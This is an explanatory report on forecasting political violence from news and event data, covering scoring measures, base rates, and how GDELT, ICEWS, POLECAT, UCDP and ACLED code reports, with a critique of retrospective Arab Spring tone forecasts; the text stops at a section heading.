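# Predicting Conflict from News and Big Data: Claims, Evidence and Critiques

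## What conflict forecasts predict and how they are scored

Conflict forecasters try to estimate, weeks or years ahead, where political violence will break out and how many people it will kill. Governments, the United Nations and aid organisations use these estimates to plan relief and, less often, to try to prevent the violence. Much of the recent work rests on the claim that the news records tension before violence breaks out and that computers can now read all of it. News also arrives every day, while the economic and political statistics that forecasters would otherwise use can come years late and cover only some countries. Some projects, such as the databases GDELT and ICEWS, use software to turn news reports into lists of events. Others feed the words of the articles into a statistical model.

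How well conflict can be predicted depends on what is being forecast. "Will there be violence?" combines several questions, and a system may do well on one and poorly on the others.

### What there is to predict

Researchers define an onset as the start of violence in a place that was at peace just before, and escalation as the worsening of violence already under way. *Introducing a Global Dataset on Conflict Forecasts and News Topics* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024) describes a public forecasting service with separate targets for the two. Its lowest threshold is any violence, meaning at least one death from organised armed force. A higher threshold, called armed conflict, is 0.5 deaths a month per million inhabitants, or one death a month in a country of two million and forty in a country of eighty million. For places already at war, the service forecasts intensity, the average number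 of deaths per head over the next three or twelve months, because a warning that an existing war will continue has little use.

All of these targets concern violence inside countries. Mueller and colleagues state that they do not predict the invasion of one state by another, so a good score on their targets is not evidence that the model could have foreseen Russia's attack on Ukraine in 2022. Protest is also a separate target, because death counts miss demonstrations in which no one is killed, even those that destabilize a government.

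The final size of a war is uncertain even after the war has begun. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) simulates civil wars that start at a given size and grow or shrink from year to year according to a general model of escalation. The simulated death tolls varied widely between runs, both for four invented wars and for real wars that were under way in 2008. The fighting escalated dramatically in some runs and changed much less in others.

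A model that forecasts one target well may forecast another badly, as results from VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, show. Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run the system, and many other forecasters use it as their benchmark. *ViEWS2020* (Hegre, Bell and colleagues, 2020) combined 16 country-level models of violence, one of them trained only on onsets, defined as the first month in two years with at least 25 battle deaths. The onset model scored badly overall, because most months of violence belong to ongoing wars, but it was better than the others at identifying the first month of a new conflict. The team could include such a specialist model only after it stopped weighting all models equally, because in a simple average the model's poor overall performance made the combined forecast worse.

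A forecast also needs a unit of place and time. Most systems use the country-month (one country in one month) or the grid-cell-month, where the cell is a square of half a degree on each side, about 55 km at the equator. About 65,000 such cells cover the world. A forecast by cell is more useful to an aid agency deciding where to put a warehouse, but far fewer observations include any deaths. In the VIEWS data, the death count is zero in 87% of country-months and 99% of cell-months. Schincariol (2026), in *The geometry of conflict*, found deaths in only 0.2% of observations for cells in Africa and the Middle East. He adds that news reports, the usual source of conflict data, are often vague about where a killing took place. Deaths are more common when the unit is a whole country over a whole year. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) counted 77 countries, or 40% of the total, with at least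 one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025.

The number of deaths that counts as "violence" tends to depend on the unit being forecast. The VIEWS team raised its threshold from one death to 25 for a country-month, to make the warnings more relevant, but kept it at one for a grid cell, where 25 deaths in a month are rare. Rød, Gåsste and Hegre (2024) found in *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems* that key settings vary considerably between systems, but that the systems largely overlap in the countries they rank as most at risk. Much of that overlap arises because violence tends to return to places that have recently had it.

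### The conflict trap

Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, measured how strong this tendency is. They used monthly death counts from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), whose staff compile conflict records from reports. They counted an onset whenever a month with a death followed a month without one, and excluded the later months of the same episode. This gave 2,112 onsets in 56,005 country-months, or 3.8%.

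The risk varies widely around the average, depending on how recently a country had violence. The risk that violence comes back is near 40% just after it ends, then falls steadily to about 0.5% a month after two years and about 0.2% a month after ten. Almost 90% of onsets come within two years of the last violence. Countries with recent violence tend to fall back into it, which researchers call the conflict trap.

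Part of the effect comes from the definition. A single month without a death ends an episode, so an insurgency that kills people in January and March but not in February counts as two outbreaks. Many of the early relapses are presumably of this kind. Requiring a longer quiet spell would make the trap less steep, but the gap between 40% and 0.2% is far too wide for the definition alone to explain.

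An onset after a long peace is called a hard onset. Mueller and Rauh required ten years without a death, while Mueller and colleagues later required more than five, so the two papers' figures for hard onsets are not directly comparable. Hard onsets are rare. At a risk of 0.2% a month, a country would go about forty years on average before violence broke out. Warnings are most useful in these cases, because it is already obvious that a country with a month-old ceasefire may see more fighting, and a government that prevents a first outbreak may keep the country out of the conflict trap altogether.

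Many forecasting models are weakest at predicting changes in violence. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) attributes this to the models finding patterns in past violence and extending them forward. It notes that even VIEWS still has trouble predicting the onset, end, escalation and de-escalation of conflict.

### Scoring a warning

An onset forecast is usually a probability for each country and month. To turn probabilities into alarms, the forecaster picks a cutoff and flags every case above it. Precision is the share of alarms that were right, and recall is the share of onsets that the model flagged. A lower cutoff catches more onsets but nearly always produces more false alarms.

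The base rate is how often the event happens overall, and it has a larger effect on precision than most people expect. Take 10,000 country-months with a base rate of 0.5%, roughly the risk in countries more than two years past their last violence. There are 50 onsets and 9,950 peaceful months. Suppose that a model catches 80% of the onsets and wrongly flags 10% of the peaceful months, which sounds respectable. It gives 40 correct alarms and 995 false ones. Its precision is 40 out of 1,035, or about 4%, and an official who acted on every alarm would be right about once in 26 times. (Plain accuracy is no help in such data. A model that always forecasts peace would be right 99.5% of the time.)

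Papers most often report a score called the AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of onsets caught against the share of peaceful months wrongly flagged, at every possible cutoff. The area under it equals the chance that the model ranks a random case that became violent above a random case that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The imaginary model catches 80% of onsets and wrongly flags 10% of peaceful months. Connecting that point to the two ends of the curve with straight lines gives an area of 0.85, which would pass as a good result.

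That 0.85 conceals the 995 false alarms. The curve uses two shares, one of the onsets and one of the peaceful months, and neither share changes when peaceful months become more numerous. Here is the same model at three base rates from the conflict trap:

| Monthly risk of onset | Onsets in 10,000 months | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (violence has just ended) | 4,000 | 3,200 | 600 | 84% |
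| 0.5% (more than two years of peace) | 50 | 40 | 995 | 4% |
| 0.2% (more than ten years of peace) | 20 | 16 | 998 | 1.6% |

The AUC is 0.85 in every row. To reach 50% precision in the middle row without missing more onsets, the model would have to cut its false alarms from 995 to 40, or 0.4% of peaceful months.

Real forecasts show much the same pattern. Mueller and colleagues report an AUC of 0.92 to 0.93 for their best model when it forecasts armed conflict up to a year ahead, and 0.84 to 0.86 for hard onsets. Precision drops much more. Over all onsets, it stays above 80% while the model catches more than half of them. For hard onsets, it is only about 20% at a cutoff that catches one in five. The area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on the base rate, falls from 0.71 to 0.15. Mueller and colleagues caution that the AUC takes no account of how rare onsets are. A precision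 of 20% is still several times better than picking countries at random, since the base rate for hard onsets is only a few per cent.

The AUC measures how well a model ranks cases without anyone having to decide how many false alarms are worth one early warning. Mueller and Rauh consider it a sensible measure when nobody knows that trade-off. It is less informative when a paper gives a single figure for all onsets together. Mueller and Rauh built a model using only a country's record of violence: the months since its last death, since its last month with 50 deaths and since its last month with 500. The model's AUC was 0.92 over all cases but 0.53 on hard onsets, which is indistinguishable from guessing. A high overall AUC may therefore reflect the conflict trap and little else, so a paper that claims to draw warnings from the news needs to report its results on hard onsets separately.

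Scores also depend on the dataset used to check the forecasts. Mueller and Rauh's full model, which draws on newspaper text, showed a long period of raised risk for Lesotho in 2014. The country was in a deep political crisis, with gunfire on 30 August in what some called a coup attempt. UCDP recorded no onset there, so the warning counts as a false alarm. Belarus counts as a miss because UCDP recorded violence in August 2020 that the model had not predicted.

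### Scoring a death toll

Forecasts of how many people will die need other measures. Measuring the gap between the predicted and actual number of deaths works badly when the actual number is almost always zero. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, point out that the best single guess for a tense but peaceful country tends to be close to zero, which gives no warning. An average can also mislead, because a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both average 1.2 deaths, though only the first describes a possible war.

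Models that have so few deaths to learn from also tend to produce blurred maps. Schincariol gives the example of the Kenya-Somalia border in the first half of 2023, where VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 cells, spread around the places where people had died the year before. Only seven cells reached that level.

Hegre and colleagues therefore asked the teams in their prediction challenge for a range of possible death tolls with a probability for each. Their main score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), measures how far this forecast is from the actual toll, and lower is better. They illustrate it with two forecasts. The first gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101. The second gives a 50% chance of no deaths and a 50% chance of 120. If nobody dies, the first scores about 1 and the second 30. If 101 people die, the first scores about 82 and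 the second 30. When the two outcomes are weighted equally, the second forecast has the better average, 30 against 41. But if nobody dies in 99 cases out of 100, as in the grid cells, the first averages about 1.8 and the second still 30. When nearly every case is peaceful, an average score mostly rewards correct forecasts of peace.

Forecasts are usually compared with a no-change baseline, which predicts that the next period will be like the last one. This baseline performs surprisingly well because peaceful countries mostly stay peaceful and wars mostly continue. Hegre and colleagues report that in the VIEWS competition that preceded the 2023/24 challenge, most models did worse than the baseline on common measures. However, the baseline always forecasts peace in a peaceful country, so its recall on hard onsets is zero by construction. A model with a higher average error than the baseline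 can therefore still be more useful for early warning.

The baseline matters just as much for judging apparent successes. PRIO (2025), the Oslo peace research institute behind VIEWS, says the model has a strong record because it correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. That may well be a good result, but to know, one would have to count how many the previous year's list would have got right. It would probably have got several, since the worst wars seldom end within a year.

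### Past data and the real future

A model can always be made to fit the cases used to build it, so researchers test it out of sample, on other cases and ideally on later ones. Mueller and Rauh fixed their model's settings on data up to January 2005 and forecast the following month. They then added that month's news and deaths to the data, refitted the model and forecast the next month, and so on until August 2020. At each step the model used only data that a forecaster could have had at the time.

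Information from the future can still leak into tests on past data. Mueller and Rauh warn that statistical agencies revise many economic series years later, so a model that uses today's version of the 2008 figures draws on information that nobody had in 2008. Researchers also know how the past turned out, and can try many versions of a model on the same years and publish the one that did best.

A live forecast, published before anyone knows the outcome, closes off both routes. Retrospective forecasts are easy to mistake for live ones. The downloadable forecasts of Mueller and colleagues go back to January 2010, but their site opened only in July 2021, and they say that only the forecasts since then are live.

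Some evidence suggests that properly run tests on past data give a fair idea of live performance. VIEWS has published forecasts every month since July 2018. Hegre and colleagues compared the forecasts up to December 2019 with events and found that they had done roughly as well as the earlier tests on past data had suggested. The check covered only 18 months, and it included only one published set of forecasts for 18 months ahead.

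The general problem with live tests is that they are short. Teams in the 2023/24 challenge had to submit their final forecasts by 23 June 2024, for the twelve months beginning on 1 July. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, compare this to a pre-analysis plan, in which researchers publish their methods before their data come in. But few conflicts break out in a single year, and scores vary considerably from year to year. The organisers therefore also asked every team to forecast each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data up to October of the preceding year, and planned to give these forecasts about the same weight as those for the live year.

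## How news reports are turned into event data

A forecasting model cannot use a news report until someone has turned it into numbers. One way is to record each reported act as a row in a table, with columns for who did what to whom, when and where. Researchers call such records event data. A forecaster can then count, for example, the threats that a government made against its opponents each month, and check whether the counts tend to rise before violence.

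### From hand coding to the first programs

American political scientists compiled the first widely used event data during the Cold War. Charles McClelland's World Event/Interaction Survey (WEIS) and Edward Azar's Conflict and Peace Data Bank (COPDAB) both recorded dealings between states. People read newspapers and gave each event a code from a fixed list. The WEIS coders worked from the *New York Times*. They included students in Santa Barbara, a contractor for Ronald Reagan's National Security Council and cadets at the US Naval Academy, according to *PLOVER Event Data Ontology* (Schrodt, 2023), a lecture by the political scientist who later automated much of this work. COPDAB used other newspapers, and Olsen, Simon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Socio-political Events of Conflict and Unrest* that the two collections therefore emphasised different parts of the world.

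Hand coding was slow, and Schrodt and Yonamine estimate that the coders were right only about 70% of the time. Schrodt (2012) recalls in *Precedents, Progress and Prospects in Political Event Data* that researchers started almost no new event datasets between about 1980 and 1995. The main exception was his own project at the University of Kansas. Its program, KEDS, took the first sentence of each Reuters report and compared the words with lists of names and verbs. A faster successor, TABARI, followed in 2000.

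Schrodt and his colleagues then wrote a new coding scheme, CAMEO, because WEIS did not suit coding by computer. They merged WEIS categories that software could not reliably tell apart and drew finer distinctions between levels of violence, according to the *CAMEO Event Data Codebook* page from Parus Analytics, Schrodt's consulting firm. They designed CAMEO for research on third-party mediation, so it has separate codes for requesting, accepting, rejecting and halting mediation, but it became the standard scheme for event data of every kind.

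The amount of text grew greatly after 2007, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, started ICEWS. The project collected 6.5 million news stories from 1998 to 2006 about countries in the US Pacific Command's area. Its director said this was about a hundred times more than any other dataset he knew of.

### One sentence, step by step

Suppose that a news agency sends out the following report from Abuja, the capital of Nigeria, on Wednesday 13 March 2024. (The report is invented.)

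> Nigerian police on Tuesday detained 40 students who had blocked a road in Kano.

A program first has to decide whether the story is about politics. Schrodt's early searches for news about Jordan brought in reports on the basketball player Michael Jordan. Football is a more serious problem, because match reports use the bare names of countries along with words such as "battle". Sport made up as much as a third of the texts that ICEWS downloaded for Australia. Anniversaries are also a problem, because a program that works sentence by sentence may code a report on a Second World War ceremony as fighting between the United States, Germany and Japan. The Kano report has none of these problems and goes on to the next stage.

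The program then parses the sentence to work out its grammar. TABARI used a shallow parse, which labelled the parts of speech and relied on word order to find a likely subject, verb and object. PETRARCH, which replaced it in 2014, takes a deep parse as input, a full tree of how the phrases depend on each other. The tree shows that "who had blocked a road" describes the students, not the police. Deep parsing takes a great deal of computing time. *Creating a Real-Time, Reproducible Event Dataset* (Beieler, 2016) gives TABARI's speed as more than 10,000 sentences a second and PETRARCH's as about 100. For the Kano sentence, either method should find the subject "Nigerian police", the verb "detained" and the object "40 students".

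Next the program looks up the subject and object in an actor dictionary. According to Lautenschlager's *ICEWS Events and Aggregations*, the ICEWS dictionary has separate entries for named actors and for general groups such as police or students. Each general group appears only once, and the program attaches a country to it from the text, so "Nigerian police" becomes police plus Nigeria. The sentence does not give the students' nationality, so the program has to infer it.

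Named people are harder to code because their jobs change. Lautenschlager gives the example of Aung Min of Myanmar, whose entry lists him as minister of transport from 2003 to August 2012 and as an official of the executive office after that. The code for his name therefore depends on the date of the story. Somebody has to keep thousands of such entries current, and a new rebel group goes unrecognised until somebody adds it.

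The program also looks up the verb in a dictionary. TABARI's had about 15,000 phrases, each matched to a CAMEO code. CAMEO has 20 main categories, from 01, "make public statement", through appeals, aid, demands, threats and protests to 19, "fight", and 20, unconventional mass violence. These contain more than 200 subcategories. "Detained" falls in category 17, "coerce", under subcategory 173, which *CAMEO Conflict and Mediation Event Observations Codebook* (Schrodt and Yilmaz, 2007) defines as "Arrest, detain, or charge with legal action". Every code has a fixed hostility score, so the program can immediately assign one to the event, such as −5.0 for an arrest.

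An event's location can be hard to determine. The report mentions Nigeria and Kano, which is the name of both a city and a state, and has an Abuja dateline. Beieler gives the example of a sentence in which the American president, speaking in the Rose Garden, denounces Russian actions in Syria. The sentence names several places, but he argues that the denunciation should probably have no location. According to lecture notes from Parus Analytics, GDELT's early software could often identify only the country where an event happened, and it then used the country's central point. A map of the records can therefore show violence where none occurred.

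Finally, "Tuesday" and the date of the report together give 12 March. The result is the first row below.

| Date | Source (who) | CAMEO code (did what) | Target (to whom) | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2024 | Nigeria, police | 173, arrest or detain | Nigeria, students | −5.0 | Kano, Nigeria |
| 12 March 2024 | Nigeria, students | 144, obstruct passage | Unspecified | −7.5 | Kano, Nigeria |

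A program that handles the second verb would add the other row, for the students blocking a road. One sentence often yields several events. In a real example from Schrodt, Iraqi leaders criticised Turkey for bombing Kurdish militants, and TABARI recorded the criticism and the bombing separately. The date in the students' row is doubtful, since they may have blocked the road on Monday. The row also has no target. ICEWS fills such gaps, mostly in protest records, with a placeholder called "Unspecified Actor".

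The table omits much of the report, including the number of students and any hint of why they were in the road. A forecaster who works only from the table cannot tell whether the arrest involved two students or two thousand.

### The Goldstein score

The hostility score comes from a scale that Joshua Goldstein, an international relations scholar, published in 1992 for the WEIS codes. Schrodt (2007) adapted it to CAMEO in *CAMEO Scale*. It runs from −10 for the most hostile acts to +10 for the most cooperative. An air strike scores −10, a threat of military force −7, a neutral statement 0, economic aid +7.4 and a ceasefire +9. Forecasters can use the scale to reduce a month of mixed events to one number.

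The score depends only on the code, so a protest by ten people gets the same score as a protest by ten thousand, as the UK's Office for National Statistics notes. Lautenschlager makes the same point about killing one person and killing a thousand. She adds that large events tend to produce more records because they attract more reports, so the number of records gives a rough indication of size. How well this works depends on whether reporters can reach the place and whether the database removes repeated reports.

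Some of the values are hard to defend for conflict inside a country. A peaceful rally scores −6.5, so when students march and the police arrest them, the march counts as more hostile than the arrests. Confiscating property, at −9.2, counts as slightly worse than torture, at −9.0. The history of the scale probably explains this. In Goldstein's original list, which Portland State University's *Goldstein Scale for WEIS Data* reproduces, −9.2 belongs to seizing a "position or possessions", an act by one state against another. The score seems to have carried over to the nearest CAMEO code, which also covers police taking a trader's goods.

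Averaging the scores can also mislead. A month with one ceasefire and one air strike averages −0.5, almost the same as a month in which officials only made pessimistic comments (−0.4 each). Surrender scores +10, the highest value on the scale, although it may be the worst event of the war for the side that surrenders.

Many users therefore count events by type. Users often simplify the codes by grouping them all into four classes: verbal cooperation, material cooperation, verbal conflict and material conflict. The arrest in Kano is material conflict.

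### GDELT and ICEWS

Kalev Leetaru and Schrodt introduced GDELT in 2013. It applied TABARI and CAMEO to far more news than earlier projects had used, and its records go back to 1979. The records for the early years come mainly from the news agencies Agence France-Presse, the Associated Press and Xinhua. The records also draw on BBC Monitoring, which translates foreign broadcasts, from 2000, on Google News from a few years later, and on machine-translated news from about 2013. GDELT now covers news in more than 100 languages and adds new records every 15 minutes.

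Its software also codes the full text of articles, whereas KEDS coded only the opening sentence. This picks up events mentioned in passing, as well as more background, such as a paragraph near the end about last year's riots.

GDELT attaches further measures to each record, which GDELT Project's *GDELT Data Format Codebook* sets out. Average tone is a score for how positive or negative the wording is in the articles that mention the event. Three counts give the number of mentions, of sources and of articles, and serve as a rough guide to importance. More recent records also carry a link to a source article, so a user can open it and see whether the coding is right. (A second GDELT product, the Global Knowledge Graph, lists the people, organisations, places and themes in each article and does not depend on CAMEO.)

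GDELT uses the counts to record repeated coverage. If thirty websites carry the Kano report word for word, GDELT should create one record with thirty articles. But if a newspaper writes that "security forces rounded up protesters in northern Nigeria", the actors and the place no longer match, and GDELT creates a second record for the same arrest. The number of records therefore depends partly on how many different ways journalists describe an event.

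Whether this repetition is a fault depends on how the data are used. GDELT is in effect a catalogue of everything that the news reports, and a user who wants to know what the world's media are paying attention to has good reason to keep the repetition. ICEWS had a narrower purpose. Its staff turned the events into weekly or monthly numbers for each country, which went into forecasting models. These models need a stable chronology, in which the numbers rise from one year to the next because more happened rather than because the database added newspapers.

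GDELT's raw counts do not meet that requirement, because the supply of news has grown so much since 1979. A common remedy is to use shares instead of counts. *Conflict Event Modelling* (Halkia, Ferri and colleagues, 2020), a study from the European Commission's research centre, divided the number of events in each class by the total for that country and month. To remove noise, it also tried keeping only records with more than 100 mentions. Forecasters often most need to watch countries where the government represses the local press and foreign reporters take little interest, and Halkia and colleagues admit that this filter may hide events there.

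ICEWS did not fully achieve a stable chronology either. Lautenschlager remarked that bigger events produce more records, so some repetition stays in the data. Schrodt (2012) argued that duplicates help forecasting because editors repeat what they think matters, which amplifies the signals a model needs. But he considered duplicates a serious problem for measuring long-term trends in what actually happened, because newsrooms change. Reuters, for example, cut its reporting dramatically during a crisis at the company between 1998 and 2002, so a count of its stories from those years would make the world look calmer than it was.

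Olsen and colleagues describe GDELT as about ten times larger than ICEWS and less conservative about what it includes. Several researchers have measured how many of the records in each database are wrong, and a later section covers their results.

### Programs that learn from examples

A phrase that nobody has entered in the dictionary produces no event. Halterman, Schrodt and colleagues (2023), in *Creating Custom Event Data Without Dictionaries*, report that the open-source CAMEO dictionary had no patterns for sexual assault or roadside bombing after more than twenty years of work. Extending a dictionary also takes a lot of labor. Fifteen Arabic-speaking students needed 750 hours in total to translate 9,000 of the CAMEO verb patterns, and the actor dictionary took hundreds of hours more.

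Programs that match phrases also have difficulty with context. "Rolled into town" describes help if the subject is an aid convoy and an attack if it is an armoured column, but a program can distinguish the two only if someone has anticipated both. "Strike" can mean a work stoppage or a missile attack.

To address this, the ICEWS contractors replaced TABARI with BBN's commercial coder, known first as SERIF and later as ACCENT. BBN also extensively revised the CAMEO definitions. The public can read the revised coding manual and part of the actor dictionary but not the verb dictionary, so outsiders cannot fully check why a sentence received a particular code.

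Later systems do not use a verb dictionary. POLECAT, the dataset that replaced ICEWS, uses a scheme called PLOVER, which reduces CAMEO's 20 categories to 16. PLOVER records a type, a mode and a context for each event, which correspond roughly to what happened, how and why. The Kano arrest would have the type COERCE and the mode "arrest", with a context such as "pro-democracy" if the rest of the article explained what the students wanted. CAMEO includes the purpose in the event code, so a rally for a change of policy and a rally for rights have different codes. It can therefore record a purpose only for the few kinds of event that have such codes.

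The program behind POLECAT starts with a language model that a company had already trained on billions of words. Halterman and colleagues trained it further on a few hundred examples for each type of event, which people had labelled as belonging to the type or not. The model can recognise phrases that were not in its training text, because it has learned which words occur in similar settings. It processes up to about 450 words at once, whereas the older programs processed one sentence, so it does not code the same arrest three times when three sentences of a story mention it.

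To fill in the rest of the record, a separate model extracts the words that name who carried out the act and who suffered it. The program then searches a stored copy of Wikipedia for each name and looks up the person's position at the time. This spares researchers most of the work on the actor dictionary. However, *Measurement of event data from text* (2025), a review from the University of Texas at Dallas, notes that many local figures have no Wikipedia page and that a new actor may not get one for some time. Rebel commanders are likely to lack a page in the first weeks of an uprising.

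POLECAT's model tends to find too many events, whereas an old program missed events. Schrodt said in 2023 that the new model produced too many false positives. For instance, when a story describes police breaking up a protest, the model often adds a MOBILIZE event, which is a reasonable inference because the police must first have been sent there. To limit such additions, the team publishes only cases that score above the 90th percentile.

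The model's training may contribute to the problem. Half of the training examples for each event type were positive, although no type makes up close to half of the news. Halterman and colleagues write that this may or may not matter. The low base rates of most event types suggest that it could.

Other groups have trained models specifically on political text. The best known is ConfliBERT, a version of Google's language model BERT trained on writing about politics and conflict. Researchers have used it to label the sources and targets of CAMEO events. Dai and colleagues, whose work the Dallas review also covers, generated artificial news sentences as training data by filling the old dictionaries' patterns with random actors. This avoids hand labelling, though the model presumably has the same gaps as the dictionaries.

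Translation is a weak point for nearly all of these systems. POLECAT uses Google's software to translate foreign-language reports into English before coding them. According to the Dallas review, translation losses are largest for languages with little digital text. More recently, researchers have begun using large language models to code events directly, as discussed later in this report.

### Records that people compile

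Two of the most widely used conflict datasets still depend on human readers. UCDP, the Uppsala programme whose death counts Mueller and Rauh used, records an event only when an organised group's use of armed force directly kills at least one person at a specific place and date. Software first searches news archives for words such as "kill" and "massacre". Specialists on each region then read the reports and enter the events, with the exact village and day if possible.

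The Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project (ACLED) has a wider scope and includes events in which no one died. It covers battles, explosions, violence against civilians, protests, riots and some non-violent developments, such as peace talks and high-level arrests. ACLED (2023) says that trained researchers around the world gather reports from sources in more than 75 languages, and that the data go through several stages of review before each weekly release.

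The Kano incident would not appear in UCDP because nobody died. ACLED would probably record it as one event, a protest in which the police intervened, while GDELT could have several rows for it. The human-coded datasets are much smaller as a result. Olsen and colleagues counted about 316,000 events in UCDP's dataset and nearly two million in ACLED's. But human coders can compare several reports of the same incident and decide what most likely happened. Forecasters therefore tend to use UCDP or ACLED as the outcome to predict, and GDELT or ICEWS as a source of early signs.

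Human coders read many of the same news agencies' reports that the programs process, so the two methods are not fully independent. An event that no journalist reports is likely to be missing from both.

### What is still running

ICEWS has ended. DARPA paid for its development, and the Political Instability Task Force, a research group with CIA funding, later helped produce the data. Public releases began in 2015, stopped in late 2019, resumed in May 2020 and ended permanently in April 2023. Anyone can still download the archive, but only US government users can access the source articles.

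POLECAT took over in the same month, also with money from the task force. Scarborough's *POLECAT Documentation* describes a weekly dataset that starts in 2018 and draws on more than 1,000 sources in seven languages. The team planned to extend it back to 2010, but Schrodt reported in 2023 that the price of the old articles and the computing time, about 16 hours for each week of news, were delaying this. It is unclear whether the weekly releases have continued through 2026. A forecasting system that depends on such a feed can lose it at short notice, as ICEWS users found.

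GDELT is still free to download, with support from Google, and continued after a 2014 dispute over the rights to its source articles. The GDELT Project site offers the raw files and online tools for people without programming skills. The exact coding software is not public. Another service, GDELT Cloud's *Event Coding*, groups GDELT's articles into stories and has a language model code them under an extended version of CAMEO. The model extracts specific facts from the text, and a published formula turns them into a number, which replaces the fixed score for each type of event. How closely this service is connected to the original project is unclear.

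UCDP, a programme of Uppsala University, relies on public research funding. It issued version 26.1 of its event data in 2026 and publishes provisional monthly data between yearly releases, so forecasters can check a live forecast within weeks. ACLED is a non-profit that has drawn much of its money from governments. As of October 2024, anyone with a free account could access its data, but it has changed its terms from time to time.

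The table sets out the main differences between the five datasets.

| | Source texts | Coder | Unit | Start | Duplicates | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDELT | News in over 100 languages | Software, with CAMEO codes | One act by one actor towards another | 1979 | Merges matching records and counts mentions; differing reports stay separate | Free |
| ICEWS | International and regional news | TABARI, then BBN's coder, with CAMEO codes | One act by one actor towards another | 1995 (ended April 2023) | Some remain; big events have more records | Free archive; articles for US government only |
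| POLECAT | Over 1,000 sources in seven languages | Trained language models, with PLOVER codes | One act by one actor towards another | 2018 | Avoids repeats within a story | Free; articles for US government only |
| UCDP | News, reports by organisations, some social media | Regional specialists | An incident with at least one death | 1989 | Coders combine reports | Free |
| ACLED | Local, national and international sources in over 75 languages | Trained researchers | An incident of violence or protest, or a related development | 1997 in Africa, later elsewhere | Researchers combine reports | Free account (2024 terms) |

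## Forecasts made after the fact: news tone and the Arab Spring

The best-known claim that the news can predict revolutions predates GDELT and was not based on event data. In September 2011 Leetaru (2011), then at the University of Illinois, published *Culturomics 2.0* in the online journal *First Monday*. He used a computer to score how positive or negative the news had been over thirty years, and wrote that its tone had "forecasted the revolutions in Tunisia, Egypt, and Libya", three of the early 2011 uprisings that journalists called the Arab Spring. All three had begun before he did the analysis, so the forecasts were retrospective.

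The title refers to culturomics, the study of cultural trends by counting words in millions of digitised books. Leetaru applied the idea to news and also analysed the tone of each report and the places it mentioned.

### How Leetaru measured tone

Most of the results come from the Summary of World Broadcasts, which a British monitoring service has produced since just before the Second World War. The service transcribes and translates a sample of newspapers, broadcasts and other sources from more than 130 countries. Leetaru used the part from 1979 onward, which contains about 1.2 billion words. He also used the *New York Times* from 1945 to 2005 and English-language Google News from 2006 to 2011.

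The press release, *'Culturomics 2.0' forecasts human behavior by supercomputing global news* (2011), emphasised the scale of the work, citing more than 100 million articles, a supercomputer, and a network of 10 billion people, places and things. But Leetaru reproduced the published findings with smaller and more conventional methods. The main Egyptian result is based on 52,438 articles, about 135 a month.

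The computer scores an article by comparing its words with lists of positive words, such as "good" and "nice", and negative words, such as "terrible" and "awful". New Atlas, a technology news site, describes two versions. One subtracts the percentage of negative words from the percentage of positive words, so a 200-word report with four positive words and ten negative ones would score 2 − 5 = −3. The other averages the words' ratings from a dictionary, which range from very negative to very positive.

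The score reflects both what happened and how the reporter described it. Leetaru gave the example of a college football game, in a passage quoted in Xray Delta's *Cool Analytics* (2012). Both teams' home-town papers report the same facts, but the losing team's paper sounds gloomier. He thought the reporter's framing was useful for forecasting. In slides for *The GlobalNet Project*, his plan to model unrest around the world, he noted that two identical attacks can have very different effects if one gets isolated factual reports and the other widespread condemnation.

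For Egypt, Leetaru calculated the average tone score for each month from all articles that mentioned an Egyptian city. He then calculated how many standard deviations each month was from the average for the whole period. The standard deviation measures how far a typical month is from the average. If monthly tone followed a bell curve, only about one month in 740 would be more than three standard deviations below the average.

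One weakness of this procedure is that it scores the whole article, not just the passages about the country. A report on a war elsewhere that mentions peace talks in Cairo therefore lowers the score for Egypt.

### What the charts showed

Protests began in Egypt on 25 January 2011, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February. Leetaru found that the tone for 1 to 24 January was more than three standard deviations below average, which had happened only once before in the 32 years. The 13,061 articles that mentioned Mubarak were also at their most negative in three decades, according to Big Think's *Computer Uses Ordinary Journalism to Forecast the Future*. The Mubarak result is not independent evidence, since many of those articles presumably also mention Egyptian cities.

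Other sources gave a weaker or later signal. Egyptian and Arabic-language sources showed a smaller fall in tone, which Leetaru attributed to censorship. Web-only news lagged the monitored broadcasts and newspapers by about a month, which would have put the dip after the uprising began, and the *New York Times* lagged the web. The delay matters for GDELT, which relies heavily on online news.

The results for the other countries are less clear-cut. In Libya the tone fell sharply to an unusual low. In Tunisia, according to Zawya (2011), the two weeks before President Ben Ali's resignation were only the sixth most negative period in thirty years. Tunisians had already been protesting for weeks by then, so the negative tone in that period came too late to be a warning of unrest. The ranking also fits badly with Leetaru's statement that the tone for Egypt, Libya and Tunisia reached "sharply lower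 levels than previously seen".

Saudi Arabia, by contrast, showed no sharp fall in tone. There was talk of an uprising there in March 2011 and the news was fairly negative, but it had been as negative several times in the previous ten years. Leetaru concluded that this pointed to stability. For Serbia, he charted the share of articles that mentioned a Balkan ethnic group, to distinguish ethnic conflict from other kinds of unrest.

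| Country and period | Tone | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, January 1991 | More than 3 standard deviations below average | Mubarak stayed in power for 20 years |
| Egypt, March 2003 | Sharp fall, but above that level | Mubarak stayed in power for nearly 8 years |
| Egypt, 1–24 January 2011 | More than 3 standard deviations below average | Mubarak resigned on 11 February |
| Tunisia, before Ben Ali's resignation | Sixth most negative period | Ben Ali fled on 14 January 2011 |
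| Libya, 1–15 February 2011 | Sharp fall to an unusual low | Uprising and civil war |
| Saudi Arabia, March 2011 | Negative, but no lower than before | The monarchy survived |

### False alarms that nobody counted

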